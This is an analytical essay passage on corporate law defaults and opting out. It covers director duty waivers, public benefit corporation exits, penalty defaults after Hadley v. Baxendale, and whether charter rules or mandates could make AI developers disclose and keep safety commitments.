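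Later research was less favourable. *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders’ Wealth* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that legislators wanted to help small, growing companies raise money but wrote the waiver laws for companies of every size. The underlying study, which followed 9,692 American companies from 1996 to 2017, found that the laws tended to harm research and innovation, although small companies benefited. The harm was smaller where managers owned more stock or more of the directors were independent. The benefit to small companies fits the event study, in which companies with less than $1 billion in assets gained 2.3 percent and larger ones 0.7 percent. A waiver that helps a start-up attract investors may, at an established company, just make it easier for executives to take its best ideas elsewhere.

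### Partnerships and LLCs

Some businesses that sell ownership units to the public are limited partnerships or LLCs rather than corporations. Many of the listed ones are in the energy industry. Their managers act much like a corporate board and by default owe investors the same duties of care and loyalty. But in 2004, after a court decision raised doubts about how far such firms could limit those duties, Delaware's legislature confirmed that they may eliminate them. The main obligation they cannot remove is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a much narrower duty not to defeat the purpose of the agreement.

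For *Contractual freedom under Delaware alternative entity law*, Manesh read the governing agreements of all 85 Delaware limited partnerships and LLCs that were publicly traded in June 2011. Seventy-five of the agreements (88 percent) either waived managers' fiduciary duties completely or eliminated liability for breaching them.

Defenders of this freedom had argued that firms would replace the duties with other safeguards. An agreement might require managers to pay out spare cash, so that they had less to waste, or set a date for the firm to dissolve and return investors' money. Manesh looked for these substitutes and found that most firms had either none or ones that barely restrained managers.

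The firm's sponsors write the agreement and offer it to the public take-it-or-leave-it. Leo Strine and Travis Laster, two Delaware judges who had decided many disputes over such agreements, reported in *The Siren Song of Unlimited Contractual Freedom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) that they saw no evidence of arm's-length bargaining between sponsors and investors. They added that the agreements varied so much that investors had trouble evaluating them.

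Investors who can negotiate seem to do better. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor Rights in Non-Listed LLCs* (2016) describes a study of 289 agreements from unlisted Delaware LLCs. When the parties dropped a default protection, they replaced it with an equivalent one. But the LLCs' parent companies had filed these agreements with securities regulators, so the members were probably better advised than most small investors.

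The 88 percent figure shows that public investors will buy units without the protection of a duty of loyalty. It doesn't show how many ordinary corporations would waive the duty if they could, because sponsors who wanted broad waivers may have avoided the corporate form to get them. A buyer who knows about the waiver can offer less for the units, which compensates the buyer but no one else.

### Public benefit status

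Of these four protections, only a PBC's mission is meant partly for people outside the company. When Delaware created the form in 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90 percent of each class of shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two thirds to leave. In 2015 the legislature lowered the threshold for becoming one to two thirds. In 2020 it repealed both special requirements, so a company can now enter or leave with the ordinary majority vote for a charter amendment.

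The change made it easier for listed companies to become PBCs, as the software company Veeva Systems did in 2021. But existing PBCs that had relied on the statute for the two-thirds rule lost this protection without a vote of their own shareholders, while those that had written the rule into their charters kept it. Hansmann's point that lawmakers can update a default for everyone is usually a reason to rely on defaults, but in this case it is a reason to put the supermajority in the charter.

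Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes that listed as a PBC in 2021, has since given up that status. Its shareholders approved the change on June 3, 2026, by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). At the same meeting they approved the sale of its shoe business. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary* describes the company's plan to buy computer chips for AI and make money from them, and puts the vote required for the charter amendment at two thirds of the voting power. Delaware no longer imposes that threshold, so it would have come from Allbirds' own charter, but it did not prevent the change.

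The vote is not good evidence of what shareholders think of public benefit missions. Allbirds combined the end of its PBC status and a change of name in one proposal. It received only 132 fewer votes than the sale of the shoe business, so hardly anyone seems to have considered it separately. Allbirds also went public with a class of insiders' shares that carried ten votes each, and how other shareholders voted cannot be determined from the totals. The environmental mission of a shoe company also had little to do with its new business. A harder test would be a vote at a company whose mission still fitted its business but had become expensive.

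xAI, then privately held, gave up its benefit status as well. With so few listed PBCs, a count of exits would not yet reveal much about how durable the form is.

### Why these rules went and others stayed

These cases suggest that opting out is common when the people who propose it gain, the people who vote on it do not lose, and standard wording is available. The table compares these cases with fair price protection, a takeover defence. Listokin found that nearly all companies kept this protection where it was the default.

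| Rule | Who gains from removing it | Effect on those who approve the change | What removal takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for careless directors | Directors | Unclear, perhaps small | A charter amendment with familiar wording | 99 of the Fortune 100 removed it |
| Duty to offer opportunities to the company | Directors, officers and investors with other businesses | Share prices rose slightly, if at all | A charter term or a board decision | Well over 1,000 public companies waived it |
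| Duties in listed partnerships and LLCs | Sponsors and managers | Buyers lose protection but may pay less | A term in the founding agreement | 88 percent waived the duties or the liability |
| PBC status | Directors a little, shareholders if the mission is costly | Usually none, or a gain | A charter amendment | Allbirds left in 2026 |
| Fair price protection | Shareholders who want a takeover | A possible gain | A charter or bylaw amendment, sometimes with a very high vote | 98.4 percent of companies kept it |

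What the proposers stood to gain explains most of the pattern. Managers or sponsors benefited from removing the first three rules and from keeping fair price protection. Companies could also have made the opportunities rule stricter, as the legal scholar Robert Clark recommended in 1986. Klausner points out that public companies were plainly free to ban their managers from taking any business opportunity, but had not done so to any significant extent. Over a thousand public companies have since loosened the rule.

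There are exceptions. Investors in Pennsylvania forced a change that managers disliked, and many founders in Georgia did not bother to adopt fair price protection, though they would probably have liked it.

It is harder to tell whether companies can opt out only if the change leaves the voters unharmed. The evidence better fits a weaker condition, that the people whose approval is needed do not object strongly enough to stop the change. Shareholders approved the waivers for careless directors, but nobody has shown that they were better off as a result, and many may not have given the question much thought. Buyers of partnership units never voted on the agreements at all.

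In *Inefficient Tailoring*, Barzuza (2018) argues that market pressure on managers to accept useful constraints is often weakest at the companies that most need them. She cites a study finding that the first companies to require directors to win a majority of the votes cast were mostly ones whose shareholders had seldom withheld votes from directors, so the rule was unlikely to unseat anyone. Other studies found that independent directors added value at companies that had appointed them only because stock exchanges began to require it. Rauterberg and Talley found that companies adopting opportunity waivers tended to be healthy, which is some evidence against a similar problem with waivers. But they acknowledge that opportunistic managers might find it easier to get a waiver at a successful company, where shareholders are less watchful.

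Whether companies opt out seems to depend less on having standard wording than on having legal permission. The partnership agreements were not standardised, yet almost all of them removed the duties or the liability, because a lawyer can abolish every duty in one sentence. Keeping the duties is just as easy. Och-Ziff, a listed hedge fund manager organised as an LLC, wrote that its directors would owe the same duties as a corporation's directors. Häusermann notes that publishers and trade associations have sold model corporate documents for more than a century, so companies hardly need a legislature to draft for them. The history of opportunity waivers supports his view that statutory menus mainly assure companies that a term is legal. The 1989 lawsuit had put the waivers' validity in doubt, and they spread only after Delaware approved them. But the spread came several years later, and legal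 certainty alone does not explain that delay.

Companies also often opt out when they are already rewriting their documents for a larger purpose. Almost half of the opportunity waiver disclosures appeared in paperwork for initial public offerings, partnership sponsors wrote their waivers before selling units, and Allbirds dropped its mission while changing its entire business. Adding one more clause then costs almost nothing, and investors who want the larger deal have little reason to vote it down over that clause.

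PBC status is unusual in this pattern because its weakness may help it last. It constrains directors so loosely that they gain little by removing it, and it can even help them resist a takeover. A specific safety rule would have less of this protection. Under Larkspur's release ban, a failed test could cost the company a year's revenue, and its lawyers could remove the ban just by deleting a sentence.

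Opportunity waivers may also affect people who have no vote. Rauterberg and Talley note that even if the waivers are good for shareholders, they may reduce competition between companies that share directors or investors, which would raise prices for customers. One could not tell from a rise in the share price whether a company had become more efficient or better at avoiding competition.

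## Can a penalty default make a company reveal its safety plans?

Public companies have rarely written terms into their charters that restrict their own managers. A lawmaker who wanted to find out which AI developers take precautions, without dictating the precautions, could try a default rule that disadvantages developers who don't address them in their charters. Ayres and Gertner named this kind of rule a "penalty default" in their 1989 article, and the best-known example is Hadley v. Baxendale, a case about a broken-down mill.

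### Hadley v. Baxendale

In 1853 a broken crankshaft stopped a steam mill in Gloucester, England. Its owners, the Hadleys, hired carriers to take the shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it several days late, and the Hadleys sued for the profits lost during the delay. In 1854 the court decided that the carriers did not owe those profits. It held that a party who breaks a contract must pay for the losses such a breach ordinarily causes, but must pay for unusual losses only if both sides had them in mind when they made the contract. The judges considered an idle mill an unusual result of late delivery because a miller might well own a spare shaft. Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) point out in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* that courts in the common law world have followed the rule ever since.

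The limit on damages is a default, because a shipper can ask for fuller cover when making the contract. Suppose a delay costs most shippers £10 and a few millers £100, and carriers cannot tell them apart. If the law made carriers pay every loss in full, the millers would have no reason to disclose their higher losses. They would get £100 of cover at a price that reflected the average shipper, and carriers would take the same care with every package, which is too much for most and too little for the millers. Economists call this a pooling outcome, because all the shippers behave alike and carriers cannot learn from their behaviour which ones are millers.

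If the law instead caps damages at £10, a miller who wants more has to ask for it and explain why. The carrier can then rush his package and charge him for the extra care. Ordinary shippers have no reason to ask, so the carrier can infer from their silence that they don't need extra care. This is a separating outcome, which penalty defaults are usually meant to produce.

Unlike a majoritarian default, which succeeds when people keep it, a penalty default succeeds when the better-informed party rejects it. If a miller and a carrier had both known all the facts, they might well have agreed on £100 of cover, so a lawmaker who only wanted to imitate their bargain would not have chosen the cap.

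The cap does not always make a shipper with a lot to lose say so. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, calculate that he will do so only if the extra cover is worth more to him than the increase in price plus the cost of negotiating. Suppose the cover is worth £9 to a miller and the carrier would charge £5 more for it. The miller will ask for it if negotiating costs him £3, but not if it costs £5.

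A shipper with more at stake may stay silent even when asking for full cover is free. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objects that the standard account treats each shipper's loss as certain. In practice, a shipper with more at stake may also be more likely to suffer ordinary losses. If so, once he identifies himself, the carrier will charge him more for the first £10 of cover as well as for the rest. If he keeps quiet, he goes without full protection, but the ordinary shippers subsidise his price.

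Adler extends the argument to people who are likely to harm others, and writes that such a person "would not freely confess this trait". A careless AI developer would be in this position. Adler accepts that a penalty default can be the best rule in principle, but doubts that lawmakers can easily tell when it is.

### What silence about safety would have to cost

Suppose a state adopts a penalty default for the charters of AI developers. If a charter is silent on safety, the directors face an extra $6 million in liability. They can avoid it by putting a plan in the charter that commits the company to named tests, which an outside laboratory can check. A careful developer already runs most of these tests, so a truthful plan costs it $2 million. A careless developer would have to build the tests from nothing, which would cost $10 million. We assume for simplicity that the directors treat the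 company's money as their own.

The careful developer publishes a plan because doing so costs it 2, which is less than the penalty of 6. The careless developer stays silent and takes the penalty, since publishing would cost it 10. Investors and regulators can then tell the two apart by reading their charters. Any penalty between 2 and 10 would have this effect.

If the state raises the penalty to 12, the careless developer publishes too, so the default works much like a mandate. Outsiders can no longer identify the careless developer by its silence, but they can compare the two plans, and the careless developer has had to build its tests.

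Now suppose that nobody checks the plans. Either company can copy boilerplate about its commitment to safety for 0.5. Both do, so readers learn nothing from the text. Raising the penalty to 12, or to 100, would not help, because the boilerplate would still cost 0.5.

| Cost of silence | Does anyone check? | Careful developer | Careless developer | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nothing |
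| 6 | Yes | Publishes a plan for 2 | Stays silent and pays 6 | Which developer is careful |
| 12 | Yes | Publishes a plan for 2 | Publishes a plan for 10 | What each plan contains |
| 6 or 12 | No | Publishes boilerplate for 0.5 | Publishes boilerplate for 0.5 | Nothing |

Real checks would fall between these extremes. Suppose a false plan costs the company 20 if someone exposes it, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Lying then costs the careless developer 0.5 + 20*q* on average. When silence costs 6, the developer will prefer silence to lying only if *q* is above 27.5 percent. When silence costs 12, its best honest choice is to build the tests for 10, and it will do so only if *q* is above 47.5 percent. A harsher penalty for silence makes lying more tempting, so it requires more checking.

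Customers' reactions can change these figures. If customers treat silence as a bad sign and take away business worth 5, silence costs the careless developer 11 instead of 6, and it will build the tests. But customers may also end up paying the penalty. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, studied the rule that courts read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. Boardman argues that the rule gives insurers little reason to write more clearly, as long as their competitors bear the same penalty and policyholders ultimately pay for it. If AI developers could pass on 5 of the 6 in higher prices, silence would cost them only 1, and even the careful developer would not publish.

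### Do penalty defaults exist, and could lawmakers design them?

By 2012, according to Ayres, hundreds of articles had discussed whether penalty defaults might be better than the alternatives. The law professor Eric Posner (2006) argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* that contract law has none. *Hadley* shows why the question is hard to settle. Most shippers have only ordinary losses, so a cap on damages for unusual ones does not hurt them. The judges may have picked the rule because it suited this majority, and the pressure on millers to disclose unusual losses may be a side effect.

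Ayres replied in the same symposium with "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults". He counts any rule that induces people to reveal private information as a penalty default. One of his examples is a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so lenders who want to charge more have to tell the borrower. Schwartz and Scott answer that people reveal something whenever they change a default, so almost every default would qualify under this definition. They would reserve the term for rules that produce information the other side can use to perform the contract better.

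Who is right about existing law matters little for AI policy, because a legislature could enact a penalty default even if no judge ever had. In an exchange with Posner three years earlier, Ayres had already rejected the idea that economic theories of contract should be judged by how well they predict current rules. The dispute still matters as evidence, because if scholars cannot agree on a single clear example, nobody can have measured very well how such rules perform.

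Schwartz and Scott's main objection is that the drafters of contract law could not design a good penalty default. They call the set of such rules that drafters have produced or will produce a "null set". The drafters would have to know which terms the parties might want, what the informed party would do under each possible rule, and how much it costs to opt out. Small changes in these facts can reverse the result. In the shipping case, full compensation produces pooling if ordinary shippers accept the higher price. If they find it too high, they will ask for a cheaper contract with less cover, and full compensation will then separate them from the millers. Railways, trucks and aircraft might each need a different default.

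A state writing the rule for AI charters would have the same problem, because it would not know that the two developers' costs are 2 and 10. But it would not need the exact figures, since any penalty between them would separate the two developers. If there were many developers with different costs, a penalty of 6 would still separate those who could make a credible plan for less than 6 from those who could not.

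The objection is also narrower than it first appears. Schwartz and Scott are writing about the private bodies that draft texts such as the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in every American industry. Unlike a legislature, these bodies cannot hold hearings or call expert witnesses. Schwartz and Scott note that a rule's effects are easier to predict when it covers a smaller field, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. They also leave contracts that harm outsiders to other branches of law. Still, the cost of testing AI models changes quickly, so a legislature would have to keep revising the penalty.

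The economist Eric Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, questioned whether a penalty is necessary. Carriers could promise every shipper full compensation and offer a small discount to anyone who states how much a delay would cost. All the shippers would take the discount and have no reason to lie, because the discount is the same whatever figure they give. This solution depends on honest statements costing little to make, so it would not transfer easily to AI safety, where a careless developer gains by claiming to be careful and outsiders need expensive tests to check.

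Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that defaults favouring the weaker party are futile, because a strong party will insist on opting out. When a contract leaves out a term that only divides the gains, such as the price, he would have courts supply the term the parties would have agreed to given their bargaining power. In one case he discusses, a shipping company and a steelmaker could not agree on a price for carrying iron ore, and the court found that anything between $5.00 and $7.44 a ton was reasonable. Under Ben-Shahar's approach, a court would choose a price nearer the end of that range that favoured the stronger company.

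Founders and investors have nearly all the bargaining power when they write an AI company's charter. If the default simply required safety tests, they could opt out in a sentence, as large companies have done with the rule that careless directors owe damages. But a penalty default is meant to be rejected, and a strong party that opts out by publishing a truthful plan has done what the lawmaker wanted. The weak point, as Ben-Shahar argues, is that the strong party will look for an easier way out than publishing such a plan. His proposal for filling gaps is less relevant here, because a promise to test a model does more than divide a fixed gain between the founders and investors.

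### Conditions for an AI version

A penalty default works only if someone is worse off when the company stays silent, and at present hardly anyone is. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that American directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they took part in them or completely neglected their duty to supervise. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually owe no damages for neglecting its mission either. Outside the courts, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI companies have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions, and that they revise their voluntary commitments on their own. Most AI companies are therefore in the first row of the table. A company may publish a safety plan to please customers or staff, but it loses little by publishing nothing.

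If lawmakers created a new liability for directors, they would also have to stop companies from waiving it with a standard charter clause and limit how far companies could reimburse or insure their directors. Otherwise shareholders would pay most of the penalty, even though the directors decide whether to publish the safety plans.

An outsider also has to be able to check the plan. Larkspur's ban on releasing any model that fails a named laboratory's test would qualify, but a promise to apply "the company's current safety test" would not. To prevent boilerplate, the law would have to treat a plan without checkable terms as silence.

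In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. They could judge only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that had kept a promise privately would look the same as one that had broken it. They recommend that companies publish how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

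False safety plans are becoming somewhat riskier for companies even without a penalty default. Several states now require AI developers to publish safety and transparency records. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns that investors and regulators can compare these records with a company's other statements and take action if they conflict. In the example, this makes a false plan more likely to be exposed and exposure more damaging. But comparing documents only reveals inconsistencies, so a company that repeats the same false claim everywhere will pass unless someone examines its actual testing.

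Finally, opting out of the penalty has to be affordable for careful companies and expensive for careless ones. Schwartz and Scott think it makes no sense to make opting out of a penalty default harder, since lawmakers create such rules so that people will opt out. They are right about obstacles that burden every company equally. If filings and legal fees added 5 to the cost of any plan, the careful developer would have to pay 7 instead of 2, and under a penalty of 6 it would stay silent. The expense should come from having to run the tests. The liability would also have to return if the company later deleted its plan. Otherwise founders could publish an admirable plan with the charter and remove it by amendment before the first expensive test.

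### Comply-or-explain and other proposals

Few people have proposed penalty defaults for AI, and there seems to be no published proposal to put one in AI companies' charters. The nearest existing model is comply-or-explain, which Britain uses to make listed companies either follow a governance code or publicly explain why they have not. Because a company can depart from the code by giving an explanation, the rule makes companies reveal much more if somebody reads the explanations and penalises empty ones.

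The European Union's AI Act has a version of a penalty default for the most powerful models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the Act's safety and security duties generally apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations and offers it in the EU. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Those that decline, as Meta has, must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission expects these companies to explain the measures they have taken, according to guidelines quoted by METR. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that signatories can count on "increased trust" from the Commission.

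Companies that stay outside the code therefore have more to prove, which resembles a penalty. But they can opt out only of the code, not of the Act's duties. They give their explanations to the Commission, so investors and the public may learn little from them. A refusal to sign also doesn't show that a company is careless, since it may just think the code requires more than the Act does.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a reward instead of a penalty. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to apply. Certified developers would be protected from civil claims over their customers' misuse of a model. If that protection were worth 6 and certification cost a careful developer 2 and a careless one 10, only the careful developer would apply, as in the example. Unlike the penalty,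 the reward would shift part of the cost to people harmed by the misuse, because they would lose claims against the developer.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* offers a closer structural match, though it concerns governments. It proposes that Congress prohibit certain government uses of AI by default. To lift the prohibition, the president would have to make a submission to Congress and win its approval. The prohibition would remain if the president submitted nothing, and Congress could reject a boilerplate submission.

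Most American proposals for companies rely on mandates. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. Under a mandate, lawmakers do not have to guess what penalty would make a company disclose its plans. They still have to prevent boilerplate, so minimum standards and outside checks matter as much as the duty to publish.

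In the symposium to which Maskin contributed, Bradley Karkkainen described "regulatory penalty defaults" in environmental law, which apply only if a company fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own. A legislature could adapt this idea for AI by, for instance, requiring a six-month outside review before every major model release but exempting developers whose testing plans a regulator had approved. Developers would then have a reason to reveal what they know about testing, and the regulator could reject an empty plan.

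In the same symposium, Tamar Frankel discussed charter clauses that excuse directors from damages for carelessness. She argued that courts should apply these waivers only to the circumstances that existed when shareholders voted, and in light of the information shareholders had received. If courts agreed, a waiver that shareholders approved in 2015 might not cover the release of a dangerous AI model. Directors who wanted protection would have to describe the risks and then hold a new vote. But they would owe that description to shareholders, so they could leave out dangers that fell only on other people.

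## When should corporate law forbid opting out?

Ayres and Gertner's 1989 article gave two grounds for making a rule mandatory: to protect people inside the contract who cannot protect themselves, or to protect people outside it whom the contract would harm. A rule that no charter may excuse disloyal directors protects shareholders, who are inside the contract. A ban on releasing AI models that fail a safety test mainly protects people outside the company. Corporate lawyers have argued mostly about the first ground, and many of the best-known arguments come from a 1989 *Columbia Law Review* symposium.

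### Do share prices discipline bad charters?

In "The Corporate Contract", Easterbrook and Fischel argue from their contractarian theory that lawmakers should supply defaults and let companies replace nearly all of them. Founders bear the cost of bad charter terms, they reason, through lower share prices.

This argument depends on buyers noticing what the charter says. Dammann (2014), in *The Mandatory Law Puzzle*, describes the evidence as mixed. At least one study suggests that the banks that price new shares use public information almost efficiently, but other researchers were able to predict from public information which companies would sell their shares too cheaply. Companies also go public with takeover defences, which Easterbrook and Fischel themselves thought probably harmed shareholders. Either buyers don't mark the shares down enough to deter founders, or founders value their independence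 more than the money.

Many other countries rely less on prices. In Germany, every provision of the law on public companies is mandatory unless it says otherwise. Dammann thinks freedom to opt out works relatively better in the United States, which has widely spread share ownership, well-developed stock markets and specialised corporate courts. Shaner observed in 2022 that recent American statutes had "chipped away" at corporate law's traditionally mandatory features.

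### Amendments after investors have bought in

Bebchuk made a different objection in a 1989 article, "Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law". Even if founders choose good terms when they first sell shares, he argued, companies may later adopt bad changes or fail to adopt good ones. Founders selling shares have to persuade each buyer, while a board proposing a later amendment needs only a majority and already has the investors' money. Bebchuk (2022), in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law*, still regards these midstream problems as a basis for mandatory rules.

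Suppose Larkspur has 900 million shares, and its board proposes an amendment that is worth $30 million to the directors but costs shareholders $90 million, or 10 cents a share. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would lose $100, but her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, so she has little reason to spend an hour reading the proposal. A fund with 5 percent of the stock would lose $4.5 million and has good reason to read it. But if the board made the amendment a condition of a merger worth 20 cents a share, the fund would vote for both, although it would prefer the merger alone.

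Shareholders who dislike an amendment can sell their shares. *Amending Corporate Charters and Bylaws* (2017) explains that this puts less pressure on the company than walking away from an ordinary contract negotiation puts on the other side, which loses its expected gain. When a shareholder sells, the buyer takes her place and the company loses nothing directly. *Mandatory Arbitration and the Boundaries of Corporate Law* goes further and denies that charters and bylaws are contracts at all.

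Jeffrey Gordon's symposium paper, "The Mandatory Structure of Corporate Law", also focused on opportunistic amendments. He was less worried about charter terms at the first sale of shares, and found it "puzzling" that an otherwise efficient market would misprice them. He also considered whether standard rules are a public good, since each company that writes its own rule gives courts one less chance to clarify the common one. That seems a weak reason to make the rules mandatory, because most public companies have voluntarily kept nearly identical charters.

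If investors foresee bad amendments and pay less for their shares, as contractarians reply, the discount compensates them but does not prevent the amendments. A mandatory rule lets founders credibly rule out such amendments and so sell their stock for more. Founders could instead write their own ban on amendments into the charter, but that would also block useful changes, whereas a legislature can revise a statute.

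The midstream argument is probably weaker for shareholders now than it was in 1989. Large funds own much more of the market, and their turn against classified boards shows that they will reject proposals they dislike. However, they still cannot put their own amendments to a vote.

In his symposium article, John Coffee looked for a middle position. He argued that the most important mandatory feature of corporate law is judges' power to review what insiders do, more than any particular rule. Courts could then accept specific, limited departures from the usual duties while refusing to enforce sweeping ones, much as the Delaware judge did in *New Enterprise Associates*. But Coffee's solution works only for people who can sue, and outsiders cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission.

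### People who neither propose nor vote

The contractarians' case is weakest when a charter affects outsiders. Easterbrook and Fischel limited their claim to contracts whose parties bear the full costs. Dammann reports that Roberta Romano, another opponent of mandatory rules in the symposium, considered harm to outsiders the only persuasive reason for such rules.

Suppose that repealing Larkspur's release ban would be worth *d* to its directors and *s* to its shareholders, and would impose an expected loss of *h* on everyone else. Charter amendments need approval only from directors and shareholders, so the repeal will pass if *d* and *s* are both positive, however large *h* is. But it benefits society only if *d* + *s* is greater than *h*. If *d* is 2, *s* is 40 and *h* is 100, the directors and shareholders could approve the repeal unanimously and leave society 58 worse off.

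This absent-party problem undermines Bebchuk and Hamdani's case for reversible defaults, which relies on shareholders to refuse bad changes and assumes that the best rule is the one that maximises shareholder value. Shareholders have no financial reason to keep a rule that protects outsiders, so the company may remove it even if it was right.

Outsiders are no safer when founders write the first charter. If investors priced charters perfectly, they would pay founders less for shares in a company with a release ban, because the ban might reduce its revenue. Accurate pricing would therefore protect shareholders from bad terms but discourage founders from adopting terms that protect anyone else.

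The public could in principle pay Larkspur 50 to keep the ban, more than the 42 its directors and shareholders would gain from repeal. But to do that, millions of people would have to organise, agree on the size of a risk that Larkspur understands better than they do, and raise the money while each hoped others would pay.

Several other pressures may partly protect the public's interests. For example, if Larkspur has to compensate the people it harms, its shareholders have a reason to prevent the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Larkspur is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but Larkspur's expected payment is at most $50 million, so liability gives its shareholders only a twentieth of the incentive they should have. Liability would work much better for accidents small enough for Larkspur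 to pay for, provided that victims could prove what caused their losses.

Reputation can also deter a company from dropping a protection, especially if customers or employees would leave. It works best for harms that customers themselves might suffer. A business that buys Larkspur's model to write software may care little about how others could misuse the model.

Investors who own a slice of the whole market have more reason to oppose repealing the ban than investors who own only Larkspur, because they also own other companies it could damage. Easterbrook and Fischel reasoned similarly in a debate with Bebchuk about takeovers, arguing that diversified investors shouldn't mind how much a bidder pays because they tend to own both buyers and targets. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company, and repeal adds $10 billion to Larkspur's value but causes $30 billion of expected harm,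 of which $12 billion falls on other listed companies. The fund gains $500 million, loses $600 million and votes against repeal. If only $8 billion of the harm falls on listed companies, the fund loses $400 million and votes for repeal, although the total harm is unchanged. Such funds are therefore a better safeguard against a financial crash than against deaths or injuries, which may barely affect share prices.

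A legislature can also give some outsiders a say inside the company. German law requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Critics point out that companies don't adopt this system voluntarily, and infer that it is inefficient. The absent-party argument weakens that inference, because shareholders may reject a rule that helps workers more than it harms shareholders. But Dammann notes that workers' representatives can usually be expected to oppose hostile takeovers because they fear job losses. Employees of an AI company might likewise resist a halt that threatened their jobs or stock, so they would be imperfect representatives of the public.

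A mandatory rule could still be a bad one. Romano accepted federal mandates only where politics would produce a better result than the market, and Dammann warns that a single rule will not suit every company. A safety test fixed by statute could become obsolete within a year.

### Making it harder to opt out

Lawmakers who hesitate to impose a mandatory rule can instead use a demanding altering rule, which makes opting out harder, as Ayres suggests in "Regulating Opt-Out". The extra burden should stop some people from opting out, but not those with the most to gain.

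Making it costly to opt out could let the wrong AI companies drop safety tests. Suppose that dropping a test would save a maker of small models 3 and cause expected harm of 1, while it would save a maker of very powerful models 8 and cause expected harm of 20. An opt-out procedure that costs 5 would deter the first company, even though its savings exceed the expected harm, but not the second.

A burden on opting out also does little if the company can guide people through it. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred American banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service. Lauren Willis showed in "When Nudges Fail" (2013) that banks talked many customers into agreeing, including people who overdrew often and paid heavy fees. She calls such defaults "slippery". Workers who are automatically enrolled in a pension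 plan tend to stay in it, partly because employers seldom try to talk them out of it. A company's board is more like the banks, because it can campaign for its own proposals.

It therefore matters who must consent, as well as how hard consent is to get. Rauterberg and Sanga's *Altering Rules* (2025) analyses such rules by their process (whose consent they require) and their scope (whom the decision binds). A charter amendment is close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If an amendment creates a gain of 100, the board can draft it so that managers get 95 and shareholders 5, and shareholders may accept because the alternative is nothing. A shareholder agreement can be negotiated, but it may affect shareholders who never signed it.

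Delaware's legislature recently made such agreements more powerful. The investment bank Moelis had promised its founder a veto over many of the board's decisions. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a contract could not displace the board's central role in this way. According to *Rethinking Shareholder Contracting* (2025), the court objected because a controlling shareholder had negotiated privately with a board he effectively controlled, without the wider shareholder vote that a charter amendment requires. It did not object in principle to shifting the board's authority. Within weeks the state's corporate lawyers proposed section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which allows these contracts, and the legislature passed it that summer. While the bill was pending, Bebchuk warned in *The Perils of Governance by Stockholder Agreements (2)* (2024) that it would let companies opt out of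 charter arrangements without the usual safeguards.

Under section 122(18), Larkspur's board could, without asking the other shareholders, sign a contract giving a large investor a veto over safety spending. The contract could not override an explicit ban in the charter, which is another reason to put a release ban there.

| How the company changes a rule | Who must consent | How the parties bargain | Does anyone represent the public? |
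|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaw adopted by the board | The board | The board decides alone | No |
| Charter amendment | The board and a majority of the stock | The board makes an offer that shareholders accept or reject | No |
| Agreement under section 122(18) | The board and the shareholder who signs | The two sides negotiate | No |
| Charter amendment with a regulator's consent | The board, the shareholders and the regulator | The regulator can refuse or ask for changes | Yes, if the regulator does its job |

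Rauterberg and Sanga would require some form of consent from shareholders who would be harmed by an agreement they have not signed. Their proposal covers only shareholders, but the same reasoning supports requiring consent on behalf of the public. Requiring a supermajority of shareholders would not achieve this, because it only adds more people who gain from the change. In the example where shareholders gain 40 from repeal and the public loses 100, shareholders would repeal the release ban even if the vote had to be unanimous. A waiting period would help more, since it would give officials and journalists time to object. A regulator with a veto could weigh the harm directly, though it might know less about the model than the company does or give in to lobbying.

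### Moving to another state

A company can also escape a state's corporate law rule by reincorporating in another state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company does business. California has tried to apply some of its own rules to companies incorporated elsewhere that operate mainly in California, but in 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply those rules to a Delaware company.

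A Delaware company can normally reincorporate elsewhere with a board resolution and the approval of a majority of its outstanding stock, roughly the same consent that a charter amendment requires. Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Even a mandatory Delaware rule would therefore bind Larkspur only until its board and shareholders decided to leave.

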